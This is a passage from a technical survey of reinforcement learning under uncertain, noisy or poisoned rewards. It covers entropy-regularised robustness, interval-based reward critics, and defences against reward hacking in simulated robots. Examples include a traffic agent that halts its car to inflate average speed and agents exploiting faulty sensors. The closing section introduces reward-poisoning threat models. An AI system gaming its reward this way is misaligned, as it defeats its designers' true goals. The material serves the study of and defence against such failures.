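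By definition, if the true reward is in $U$, the policy's true return is at least its minimum return over $U$. This guarantees a minimum return but does not limit the regret. Suppose one labeller scores long strides at 2 and short strides at 0, and another does the reverse. A robot that takes long strides half the time earns 1 on average whichever labeller is right, and no other policy has a better worst case. Its regret is still 1, because the best policy for the correct labeller earns 2.

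### Rectangular sets

The inner minimum is easy to compute if the set is rectangular, which means that the adversary can choose the reward for each state and action independently of all the others. The worst choice is then the lowest allowed value everywhere, and the agent can work through the task one state at a time:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ \min \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

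When the adversary can choose each reward independently, worst-case training is ordinary reinforcement learning with the lowest allowed rewards. If the uncertainty set for the dynamics is rectangular, the adversary picks the worst allowed distribution over next states separately for each state and action.

The drawback of a rectangular set is that it allows all errors to take their worst values at once. The smallest rectangular set that contains both labellers' scores also contains the case where both kinds of stride earn a reward of 0. Every policy then has a worst case of 0, so the robot has no reason to mix its strides. A rectangular set can also have no effect on which policy is best. For example, if every reward may be wrong by up to 0.5, the worst case lowers every learned reward by 0.5, which does not change the best policy when all episodes have the same length.

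Real errors are often linked across states and time steps. One faulty speed sensor inflates the reward in many states, and one friction value affects every step. For a fixed policy, the return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Finding the worst reward in a convex set is then a standard optimisation problem, but solving it requires the weights for the whole task, which change whenever the policy does.

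Linked dynamics are harder because they also change which states the robot visits. A walker might slip on a smooth floor and trip on a rough one. An algorithm that starts from medium friction and keeps moving towards lower returns may find only the milder failure. The number of such local minima in the return can grow exponentially with the number of linked quantities. Liu and colleagues note that solving the robust objective often takes a lot of computation, and that much of the work on scalable solvers assumes rectangular sets.

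### An entropy bonus as a worst case

An approach that needs less computation uses the bonus for randomness already in soft actor-critic (SAC). The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Maximising reward plus this bonus is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a particular set of reward functions.

Take a single state with two actions, whose learned rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$. The policy chooses them with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. The adversary lowers each reward by $\Delta_i$, where a negative value raises it, within a budget ε:

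$$e^{\Delta_1} + e^{\Delta_2} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

The expected reward falls by $\pi_1\Delta_1 + \pi_2\Delta_2$. To find the largest possible fall, write $q_i = e^{\Delta_i - \varepsilon}$. The constraint becomes $q_1 + q_2 \le 1$, and the fall becomes

$$\varepsilon + \pi_1 \ln q_1 + \pi_2 \ln q_2$$

Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint shows that this is largest when $q_i = \pi_i$. The worst-case expected reward is therefore

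$$\pi_1 r_1 + \pi_2 r_2 + H(\pi) - \varepsilon, \qquad H(\pi) = -\pi_1\ln\pi_1 - \pi_2\ln\pi_2$$

The budget ε is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises reward plus entropy.

Suppose the learned reward is 2 for a fast gait and 1 for a slow gait. Let ε be ln 2, or about 0.69, the smallest budget that keeps the learned reward in the set. A robot that always uses the fast gait earns 2 if the learned reward is right, but 1.31 in the worst case. With the entropy bonus, the robot uses the fast gait 73% of the time, which earns 1.73 if the learned reward is right and 1.62 in the worst case.

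The adversary's best reply to this mixed policy is to lower the fast gait's reward by 0.38 and raise the slow gait's by 0.62. Both gaits are then worth 1.62, so the robot gains nothing by switching. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) proves this for a family of regularisers. At the optimum, the worst-case changes match the advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the policy's overall value.

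If the entropy bonus has a weight λ, the adversary's constraint uses $\Delta_i/\lambda$ and $\varepsilon/\lambda$, and the worst case is the expected reward plus $\lambda H(\pi)$ minus ε. A KL penalty has a similar interpretation, except that the constraint weights each exponential by the reference policy's probability for that action. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends this interpretation to a broad class of regularisers. The regulariser determines how much each change to the reward counts against the adversary's limit, and so which errors the policy can withstand.

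### The maximum-entropy theorems

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove the result for whole episodes and continuous actions. They assume that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action a positive probability. The adversary may choose any reward $\tilde r$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \ln \int e^{\,r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\,da\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

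and the worst-case return then equals the maximum-entropy objective. The theorem as published has a positive ε and does not subtract it. The two-action calculation shows that exact equality requires a budget of zero, and the version that Liu and colleagues prove does subtract ε. The best policy is the same either way.

The constraint averages over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can use most of its budget on a few states, and the set of allowed rewards changes with the policy. Because the penalty is exponential, this set contains rewards that are much higher than the learned one but none that are much lower across many actions. The policy is therefore well protected if the learned model underrates some actions, but much less so if it overrates them.

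A higher entropy weight can shrink or enlarge this set, depending on the budget. Eysenbach and Levine report, to their surprise, that a higher weight shrinks the set around a given reward, but they fix the budget at zero, which excludes the learned reward itself. If the budget instead rises with the weight so that it is always just large enough to include the learned reward (λ ln 2 in the two-action case), a higher weight enlarges the set.

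For dynamics, the theorem gives only a lower bound, and the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward. If all rewards are positive and episodes last $T$ steps, this reward is

$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\ln r(s,a) + H(s'\mid s,a)$$

where the second term is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily. The worst-case return over the set of dynamics is then at least $T$ times the exponential of the maximum-entropy objective computed with $\bar r$. The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice to move logarithms inside averages, so the actual worst case may be much better than the bound. Computing $\bar r$ also requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless the randomness is the same everywhere.

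The amount of the budget that a change in dynamics uses depends on the ratio $p/\tilde p$, which is large when the new dynamics make a previously likely transition unlikely. For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove that the budget is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a larger guaranteed budget.

Some ordinary disturbances fall outside the set. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine find that new dynamics fall outside the set, however large it is, unless they are noisier than the old ones, so a heavier robot with the same amount of noise would be excluded. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics have finite entropy, which excludes deterministic physics with continuous states, such as the Walker2D simulation.

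Some small reward errors also have a high cost. In another example, the reward has a quadratic penalty for deviating from a preferred action, and actions range from −10 to 10. If the adversary moves the preferred action from 0 to 1 and halves the penalty, the cost is about 2. If it only moves the preferred action, the cost is about 20, because the learned reward is then far too high for actions at one end of the range.

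### Experiments with entropy bonuses

In their 2021 simulations, Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle in the way. Without a substantial entropy bonus, the agent always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. With the bonus, it had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In a second task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both agents succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only the agent with the bonus still succeeded at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded at larger distances.

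When the experimenters knocked the puck sideways mid-episode, only the agent with the largest weight on the entropy bonus coped with large displacements. On tasks with changed masses, a large weight did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. The dynamics theorem does not explain these results, because simulated robot tasks like these usually have deterministic physics. A more direct explanation is that the agents had practised several ways to do each task.

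Eysenbach and Levine also tested the reward theorem on four continuous control tasks. Agents trained with and without the entropy bonus both earned high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with it did well under the worst-case reward. That reward is $r - \ln\pi(a\mid s)$, and its average is the maximum-entropy objective. The test therefore confirms that SAC optimises its own objective, but gives little evidence of how SAC copes with errors from a faulty sensor or a poorly trained reward model.

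### Removing rewards that differ only by shaping

An uncertainty set can contain many rewards that rank all policies the same way. Liu and colleagues propose keeping only one reward from each group whose members differ only by potential-based shaping. In their example, an agent in state 1 chooses between two actions that both lead to state 2. The rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ can each take any value from 0 to 1, so the uncertainty set is a square. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, because both actions lead to the same next state. Only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ affects the choice, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Shifting every pair so that $r_2 = 0$, for example, leaves one number to represent instead of two.

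Their invariance theorem states that, for every policy, this projection leaves the worst-case return unchanged:

$$\min_{\tilde r\in U} J(\pi,\tilde r) = \min_{\tilde r\in U_{\text{core}}} J(\pi,\tilde r)$$

Here $U_{\text{core}}$ is the projected set. The theorem assumes that the potential is zero at the start, so that shaping adds nothing to any return. In the two-state example, every policy has a worst case of 0 over the original square, because both rewards can be 0. Shifting each pair until $r_2=0$ and ignoring later rewards changes the worst case to minus the probability of action 1, so the robust policy always picks action 2. If each pair is centred on zero instead, the robust policy picks each action half the time. The theorem holds only if the reward in state 2 changes to cancel the shift. In their neural-network version, Liu and colleagues encourage this with a small extra loss,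 which does not enforce it exactly.

The projection is meant to make the adversary's search easier. With noisy estimates, the adversary wastes steps on changes that do not affect the ranking of policies. In a small grid world where Liu and colleagues solved the robust objective directly, such changes made up a substantial part of each adversary update. Removing them markedly improved the worst-case return.

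Projecting every candidate reward would be too slow for larger tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore project only the learned reward, to give $r_{\text{core}}$, and use the lower bound

$$\min_{\tilde r\in U_{\text{core}}} J(\pi,\tilde r) \;\ge\; J(\pi, r_{\text{core}}) - \lambda\,\Omega(\pi) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

where Ω is a convex penalty on the policy, such as negative entropy, and ε is the budget in units of λ. The bound is exact for entropy and KL penalties. Under the zero-potential convention, however, $J(\pi,r_{\text{core}})$ equals $J(\pi,r)$, so the bound is the same as without the projection. Any improvement must come from easier training, because the guarantee itself is no stronger.

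Liu and colleagues tested the method with PPO on simulated robots. For the four walking and running robots, they corrupted the reward during training by adding about 3 points whenever it was zero or negative, so that moving backwards could be rewarded. They scored the policies on the true reward. For Reacher, an arm that moves to a target, they trained on the normal task and moved the target by 0.1 at test time. The table gives mean returns over five training runs with an entropy bonus.

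| Task | Normal, entropy only | Normal, with projection | Altered, entropy only | Altered, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 1,187 | 2,288 |
| Walker2D | 2,862 | 3,386 | −260 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | −314 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 379 | 446 |
| Reacher | −5.98 | −4.88 | −6.05 | −5.85 |

The projection helped most on Hopper. The Reacher results with the moved target are too uncertain to show a difference. Both methods failed on Walker2D. The robot receives 1 point for each upright step, so a negative return means it was moving backwards. Under the corrupted reward, running backwards at one metre per second gives about the same reward as running forwards at two. With a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus, the robot scored 525 without the projection and 734 with it, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

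When Liu and colleagues gradually added the shaping component back to the corrupted Walker2D reward, the return fell steadily from −188 to −260, which supports the explanation that this component makes training harder. The projection depends on a good estimate of an integral over actions. With only four sampled actions per state, performance on Hopper was worse than without the projection.

The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, while these robots have continuous ones. The proof that the algorithm converges also assumes a strongly convex projection loss, which neural networks do not generally have. Liu and colleagues call the algorithm an approximate implementation inspired by the theory.

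### Errors outside the set

In the Walker2D experiment, the error was larger than the set allows. The entropy weight was 0.01, so in states where the false bonus covers a fair share of the actions, the set would need a budget of about 3 per step to include the true reward. Over 1,000 steps that adds up to about 3,000 points, more than the 2,862 the robot earned with normal rewards, so the guaranteed return would be too low to be useful.

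The same calculation applies to a false reward that is rare in the data. In the earlier example, the robot chooses between walking, standing and diving under a KL penalty, and here its reward model scores a dive at 2 instead of 0. Its true reward is at least the regularised return minus the budget needed to include the true reward function in the set.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the required budget is 1.309 and the regularised return is 1.313. The floor is therefore 0.004, and the robot dives 96% of the time. With a weight of 1, the budget is only 0.006 and the floor is 0.956, slightly above the reference policy's 0.95. But if the model scores a dive at 10, the floor with a weight of 1 drops to 0.07. For any fixed weight, a large enough false reward makes the guarantee worthless, even if the data contain almost no dives.

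A further difficulty is that how much of the budget an error uses depends on the policy. In the earlier example, where an odd pose triggers a false reading of 100, the error uses none of the budget if the policy never adopts the pose, so the guarantee holds. But a policy that holds the pose meets the error at every step and exceeds any reasonable budget. The guarantee therefore fails for the policy that exploits the fault, and a strong optimiser is likely to find that policy.

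### The cost of a wide set

These failures are a reason to use wide sets, because designers rarely know how large the errors are, and a guarantee that leaves out the true reward doesn't help them. But wide sets lower performance when the learned reward is right. The table shows this for the fast and slow gaits with learned rewards of 2 and 1, using the smallest budget that includes the learned reward. The second column gives the limit on how far the adversary can lower one gait's reward. The adversary can approach that limit only by raising the other gait's reward.

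| Entropy weight | Limit on cut to one gait | Share of fast gait | Reward if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 73% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 3.47 | 55% | 1.55 | 1.52 |

As the set grows, the policy approaches choosing each gait with equal probability. Eysenbach and Levine observe that a policy that has to be robust to everything must often do nothing. Liu and colleagues' robot experiments do not measure this drawback because they compare only agents trained with an entropy or KL term.

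The shape of the set also affects how much performance is lost. Eysenbach and Levine generated ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. Taking the lowest reward for each action, which amounts to widening the set until it is rectangular, achieved 56% of the best possible worst-case reward, while choosing actions at random achieved 60%. A third method, which looked for a single reward function whose maximum-entropy set contained all five possibilities, achieved 91%. That set also contained many other rewards, so enlarging the set need not reduce performance much if its shape is suitable. But the method needs a list of the possible rewards, which a learned reward model does not provide.

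## Simulation experiments with noisy and partly wrong rewards

In a simulator, experimenters can alter the reward an agent receives and still compute the true one. They train one agent on the altered reward, score it on the true reward, and compare it with an agent trained on the true reward. Most of these experiments add random noise to the reward, but a few add a false reward that the agent can learn to collect.

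### Surrogate rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, considered tasks where the reward takes only a few values and noise swaps one value for another. A confusion matrix $C$ describes the noise. Its entry $C(i,j)$ is the probability that the agent observes the value $R_j$ when the true reward is $R_i$. If $R$ is the list of possible values, the agent can replace each observed value with the matching entry of

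$$\hat R = C^{-1} R$$

These surrogate rewards equal the true reward on average.

Suppose a task pays +1 or −1, and a fault flips the sign 20% of the time. The surrogate rewards are +1.67 and −1.67. When the true reward is +1, the agent receives 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 1 on average, which matches the true reward. But the correction makes individual rewards noisier, raising their standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.33. If the fault flips 40% of the signs, the standard deviation rises to 4.9. At 50%, the matrix has no inverse because the observed rewards contain no information about the true ones.

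The method needs a finite list of reward values, but the walker's speed varies continuously. It also corrects each reading separately. If a robot earns about 4 points in each of a thousand similar postures and then receives −2 in another, the earlier readings are strong evidence that the −2 is wrong, but the surrogate reward does not use them.

### The distributional reward critic

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, extended the confusion matrix to continuous rewards. They divide the reward range into $n$ equal intervals of length ℓ. A true reward $r$ in interval $y$ moves to interval $\tilde y$ with probability $C(y,\tilde y)$, and the agent observes

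$$\tilde r = r + \ell\,(\tilde y - y)$$

With rewards from 0 to 6 and six intervals, for example, noise might move a true reward of 4.3 three intervals down, to 1.3.

This noise can change which policy looks best. Suppose it moves 70% of rewards to a different interval, with each of the other five equally likely. The average observed reward is then 2.9 when the true reward is 5.0, but 3.0 when the true reward is 0.9. An agent that averages its observed rewards will prefer the worse outcome, however much data it collects. The correct interval is still the most common, since 30% of rewards stay in it and only 14% land in each of the others. Chen and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the interval instead of the average reward. They call it a reward critic, although it estimates only the immediate reward.

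The general version of the algorithm does not need to know the number of intervals or the reward range. It works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for 4,000 steps, an epoch, and record each state, action, next state and observed reward.
2. Set the ends of the reward range to the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards observed in the last 20 epochs.
3. For each candidate number of intervals, train a separate network to predict the interval of the observed reward from the state, action and next state.
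4. Compare the losses of these networks. The loss rises with the number of intervals up to the true number and then levels off, because finer divisions only add empty intervals. Choose the number at which it has levelled off most often, giving recent epochs more weight.
5. For each step, find the interval to which the chosen network gives the highest probability, and shift the observed reward into it.
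6. Update the policy on the shifted rewards.

In the example, the network would learn that this kind of step usually falls in interval 4. The algorithm would then move the reading of 1.3 up by three intervals and recover 4.3 exactly.

The training loss in step 3 multiplies the usual cross-entropy by a weight of up to 2, which grows with the distance between the predicted and the observed interval. This helps when good rewards are rare, as they are early in training on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, because a network with the ordinary loss tends to assign everything to the common intervals. The weighting raised the average return on HalfCheetah from 852 to 2,127. When the algorithm kept every reward since the start of training rather than using the 20-epoch window, the many low early rewards held down its estimate of the range, and the return on HalfCheetah with clean rewards fell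 from 2,698 to 1,668.

Chen and colleagues trained four simulated robots with PPO. They divided the rewards into 6, 10 or 16 intervals and moved 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the rewards to other intervals, which gives 48 settings, each with 50 training runs. The table shows true returns for 10 intervals with half the rewards moved. The surrogate-reward method received the true confusion matrix because estimating it is impractical for robots with such complex states. Reward estimation, from Romoff and colleagues (2018), trains a network to predict the average observed reward.

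| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, clean rewards | 2,123 | 2,621 | 2,223 | −4.9 |
| PPO | 2,188 | 948 | 1,464 | −42.4 |
| Reward estimation | 2,104 | 1,166 | 1,727 | −77.8 |
| Surrogate rewards, true matrix | 2,632 | 763 | 884 | −19.0 |
| Reward critic, intervals known | 2,687 | 2,279 | 2,238 | −5.4 |
| Reward critic, general version | 2,664 | 2,259 | 2,170 | −20.5 |

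Each version of the reward critic came first, or within 5% of first, in 44 of the 48 settings. Reward estimation, the best older method, did so in 11 or 12, depending on which version it was compared with. In the other four settings, the general version lost to reward estimation by margins well within the variation between runs. In three of those four, only 10% of the rewards were wrong, so there was little to correct. The general version took 34 minutes per run, compared with 26 for plain PPO.

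These tests favour the method because the noise has exactly the form it assumes. Performance still fell sharply with six intervals and 70% of rewards moved: the method scored 540 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,054 with 16 intervals. Chen and colleagues explain that with few intervals, the noise spreads less evenly over the wrong ones, so a wrong interval can receive nearly as many readings as the right one, or more.

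Other experiments used noise that does not fit the interval model. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 to every reward did little harm to plain PPO on HalfCheetah, where PPO averaged 2,736, but roughly doubled the losses on Reacher. Replacing 40% of rewards with random values from the whole reward range did much more harm. This replacement preserves the order of rewards on average, but the observed rewards varied so widely that PPO's score on HalfCheetah fell to 1,511. With the reward critic, the score was 2,627.

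The method assumes that the true interval is the most common reading for each kind of step. This holds for a sensor that fails one time in three, but not for one that fails every time the robot adopts a certain pose. In the second case, the network would learn the false reading as the correct one for that pose and might replace an occasional accurate reading with it.

### Noise that helps

On Hopper, the one-legged robot, PPO surprisingly earned more when 10% of the rewards were wrong (around 2,700) than when it trained on clean rewards (2,123). Chen and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps the agent explore, and note that Wang and colleagues had seen the same effect. Reward estimation also raised the score on clean rewards, to 2,689, perhaps because the network's small errors act like mild noise. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed noise.

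Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add noise on purpose. Their agent trains on

$$r + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where σ shrinks steadily to zero during training. With SAC, the agent stores each noise value next to the experience it belongs to and scales it down over time. A lucky action therefore keeps its false bonus for a while, long enough for the policy to try it again.

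They prove that one training step on noisy targets makes a network's outputs more varied without changing their expected mean. They conclude that the agent's trajectories must also become more varied, but that does not always follow. If one action is far better than the rest, noise in the value estimates may leave the choice unchanged. And when a policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, wider gaps between the estimates make its choices less random.

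The experiments covered nine robot tasks, each with a dense version that rewarded progress and a sparse version that rewarded only success. The noise improved both SAC and PPO on all nine. On the dense version of CheetahFar, a running task, SAC rose from 291 to 583 and PPO from 298 to 487. On the sparse version of a block-pushing task, neither algorithm earned any reward without noise, but with it SAC reached 75.6 and PPO 40.3. Methods that reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states usually learned faster, although they need extra networks or calculations. Ma and colleagues used five random seeds, and many of the uncertainties in their results are exactly 0.00, so it is hard to tell how much individual runs differed.

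A smaller experiment shows how noisy rewards can help. In MountainCar, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. It earns 1 point at the top and receives a small penalty for every push. Ordinary SAC soon learned to avoid the penalty by not pushing at all. With noise, some pushes appeared to earn a reward, so the car kept moving, covered more of the valley and found the goal.

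### Noise that harms

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They trained SAC on three simulated robots and added an error, averaging +1, to the reward once every 50 steps. Compared with training on clean rewards, SAC did worse on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot, but better on Hopper.

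The harm is surprising given how small the errors were. One extra point every 50 steps adds about 20 points to a 1,000-step episode, while SAC earned 8,672 on HalfCheetah with clean rewards. The errors also did not depend on the robot's behaviour, and HalfCheetah's episodes are all the same length, so the best policy was the same with and without the errors.

The damage must therefore come from the way SAC learns. It stores each false reward and trains on it repeatedly. The critic raises its estimate for the falsely rewarded action, and then for the states that lead to it, while the policy shifts towards whatever the critic overrates. Gao and colleagues add that some algorithms make this worse by giving more weight to experiences that the critic predicted badly. False rewards often cause these large errors. Their algorithm gives less weight to experiences where the critic is uncertain, and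 it performed about as well with the noise as without it.

They suggest that the same overestimation encouraged the agent to explore on Hopper. This fits the MountainCar result. Random changes in behavior can help an agent that is stuck in a mediocre routine, but they mostly slow one that is already improving. Timing may also matter, because Ma and colleagues phase out their noise and Gao and colleagues did not report doing so. But nobody measured exploration on Hopper directly, and Gao and colleagues' comparison used ten runs per robot, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

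### False rewards that an agent can seek out

The outcome changes when an error depends on what the robot does, as in the earlier example of an odd pose that triggers a false reading. Suppose a robot earns one false point for each step it spends in a particular crouch, and it normally crouches in 2% of its steps. It then earns 20 false points in a 1,000-step episode, the same as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but a robot that crouches at every step earns 1,000.

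*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of such errors. The researchers gave agents plausible but flawed rewards in four environments (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid). They then made the agents more capable, for example with larger networks, longer training or finer control over actions. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

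In one traffic task, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, because merging slows the other cars. For example, suppose nine cars travel at 20 metres per second and merging would slow all ten to 15. Stopping the tenth car gives a higher average speed of 18, even though that car never completes its journey.

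In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly rather than gradually, because the agent switched to a different strategy once it passed a certain level of capability. A designer who tested only smaller networks would have had no warning. None of the environments simulated a walking or running robot, but later researchers have produced similar failures in MuJoCo and tested a defence.

### Modification-Considering Value Learning

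In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added false rewards to three standard robot tasks. Random movement rarely triggers these rewards.

- In Reacher, the arm earns a single bonus of 50 points if its tip stays in a small hidden region, away from most targets, for 15 consecutive steps, as if it were holding down a button.
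- In Ant, the false reward imitates an overloaded motion sensor. If the robot moves faster than 3.5 and hits the ground with a total force above 400, it earns ten times the force. One such step is worth at least 4,000 points, more than it earns for 1,000 steps of forward motion at that speed.
- In HalfCheetah, the false reward imitates a speed sensor that fails close to the ground. If the robot moves faster than 6 and its front tip drops below −0.23, it earns 1 point per millimetre of negative height, or at least 230 points.

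The defence treats each new experience as a possible threat to what the agent currently values. Before learning from an experience, the agent predicts how the experience would change its behaviour, and judges the result by its present standards. To have such standards, it starts with a set of clean data. For these robots, random movements were enough. The agent fits a reward model $R_\psi$ to this data and trains a critic $Q_\theta$. After that, it handles each new experience in five steps:

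1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, accept the experience.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience in every batch and one without it.
3. Run both copies from the same starting states and score them with the current reward model and critic.
4. If the copy that trained on the experience scores at least as well as the other, accept the experience. If it scores worse, discard the experience and restart the episode.
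5. Train the agent and the reward model on the accepted data.

The score of a run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R_\psi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n,a_n)$$

Suppose HalfCheetah dips its front and receives 230 points. The copy that trains on this experience learns to keep dipping. The reward model was not trained on the bonus and scores the copy only on speed and effort, so the copy scores lower if dipping slows it down. In that case, the agent discards the experience.

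Training the copies for many steps is essential. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the policy before and after a single update in a grid world, the agent still learned to exploit the false reward. One update hardly changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the critic and the reward model have already learned the false reward. Discarding every surprising reward didn't work well either, because some surprising rewards reflect real improvements.

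On the robots, Opryshko and colleagues compared the method, which is built on TD3, with plain TD3 and an oracle (TD3 trained on the true reward), using ten seeds for each. Plain TD3 learned to pursue the false rewards. In Reacher, it found the button once a target happened to lie in the hidden region. The protected agent performed about as well as the oracle on all three tasks, though slightly worse on average on HalfCheetah. In Ant, pursuing the false reward left plain TD3 with a lower return than the oracle, probably because hitting the ground hard makes the gait unstable.

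A simpler defence did nearly as well. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the random movements, trained TD3 on its predictions and accepted every experience. This also matched the oracle on all three robots, probably because their rewards depend mainly on simple quantities, such as speed or distance to a target, so a model trained only on clumsy movement can still predict the rewards for skilled movement fairly well. The frozen model was somewhat less reliable. On HalfCheetah, three of its ten runs ended below the oracle's worst run, compared with one for the full method. In one Ant run, the agent exploited an error in the frozen model, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the agent's true performance collapsed.

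The advantage of the full method was clearer in a grid world called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route there crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. With the frozen model, nine of ten runs ended below the oracle's worst run, whereas the full method matched the oracle. The robot experiments show that a reward model trained on clean data can protect an agent, but they show little benefit from the accept-or-reject test itself. The test also made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

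### What the guarantee requires

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee for each decision. Let $\pi_+$ be the copy trained with the new experience and $\pi_0$ the copy trained without it. Assume that the estimated return $\hat J$ of each copy is within ε of its true return $J$. If the agent accepts the experience, then $\hat J(\pi_+) \ge \hat J(\pi_0)$, and so

$$J(\pi_+) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_+)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi_0)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; J(\pi_0)-2\varepsilon$$

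An accepted experience therefore makes the copy worse by at most 2ε, and the agent accepts any experience that would improve the copy by more than 2ε.

How useful this is depends on ε. If the reward model is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_R$, and the critic never by more than $\varepsilon_Q$, then

$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

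With γ = 0.99 and long runs, this is about 100 times $\varepsilon_R$. A walker that earns 4 points per step has a discounted return of about 400. If the reward model is off by up to 0.5, the guarantee allows a loss of 100 points. If the model overrates a single pose by 10, the allowed loss is 2,000 and the guarantee is worthless. Opryshko and colleagues point out that the real errors are probably smaller, because the same model scores both copies and many of its mistakes cancel out. But the guarantee covers only one decision at a time, and small losses could add up over the many decisions an agent makes during training.

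The method also depends on clean data at the start. In a grid world called Box Moving, it gave no protection without initial training on such data. Some runs avoided the false reward after 100 steps of this training, and all did after 300. The method cannot detect a flaw that is already in the initial data. In the boat race, for example, the targets were part of the designers' reward, so a reward model would learn to value them and the agent would accept experiences that led it to circle.

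A change that affects only what the agent sees can weaken the evaluator. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, the evaluator's predicted rewards became inaccurate and it detected the false reward less consistently. In another grid world, a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. The method worked there only because the experimenters supplied a model of the environment whose predictions the bucket did not affect.

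The robot experiments also relied on the simulator to run both copies from the start of an episode. A physical robot would need a learned model of its own physics for this. The researchers tested such a model only in Box Moving, where it worked, and they leave more complex tasks to future work.

### A common benchmark

These defences are difficult to compare because each group chose its own reward errors, tasks and base algorithms. Chen and colleagues shuffled rewards between intervals, Gao and colleagues added occasional errors, and Opryshko and colleagues designed false rewards. No experiment has shown whether the reward critic would resist Ant's faulty sensor, or how well the accept-or-reject test works when half of all rewards are wrong.

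Gu and colleagues' *Robust Gymnasium* is a common benchmark of more than 60 tasks. Researchers can use the same software to disturb the observed reward, the observed state, the action or the environment. The disturbances can be random, or an adversary can choose them to make the algorithm perform worse. In 2025, Gu and colleagues ran existing algorithms on the benchmark and found serious weaknesses in both standard methods and methods designed for robustness. An algorithm that handles one kind of disturbance well may fail under another, so a good result with noisy rewards is weak evidence that a robot will perform well with a false reward or on a slippery floor.

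## Simulation experiments with deliberate reward attacks

Reward poisoning means deliberately altering the rewards an agent receives during training. Researchers have tested it on many of the simulated robots used in studies of random noise and faulty sensors.

### What the attacker can see and change

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what it may alter and by how much. A white-box attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm, and can look inside the agent as it learns. A black-box attacker sees only the current state, action and reward. In the online experiments below, both attackers change only the reward, so the agent still sees its true posture and the physics stay the same.

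Researchers measure an attacker's budget in three ways: the share of training steps altered, the largest change to a single reward, and the total change over training. One measure is not enough to describe an attack. For example, an attacker who lowers the reward by 25 on 1% of 600,000 steps makes a total change of 150,000. Lowering every reward by 0.25 makes the same total change, but it does not affect which policy is best if all episodes have the same length.

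Some attackers want the agent to perform as badly as possible, while others want it to learn a particular policy, which may score well on the true reward and so be harder to notice.

### Attacks that adapt to the learner

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies white-box attacks on Q-learning in tasks with finitely many states and actions. The attacker can raise or lower each reward by at most Δ. The paper proves that no attack can succeed in the long run if Δ is small enough.

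Changing every reward by up to Δ moves the agent's estimate of an action's value by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the estimate for the best action falls by this amount and the estimate for a rival rises by the same amount. The best action therefore stays ahead if

$$\Delta \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,a_1)-Q^*(s,a_2)\Big]$$

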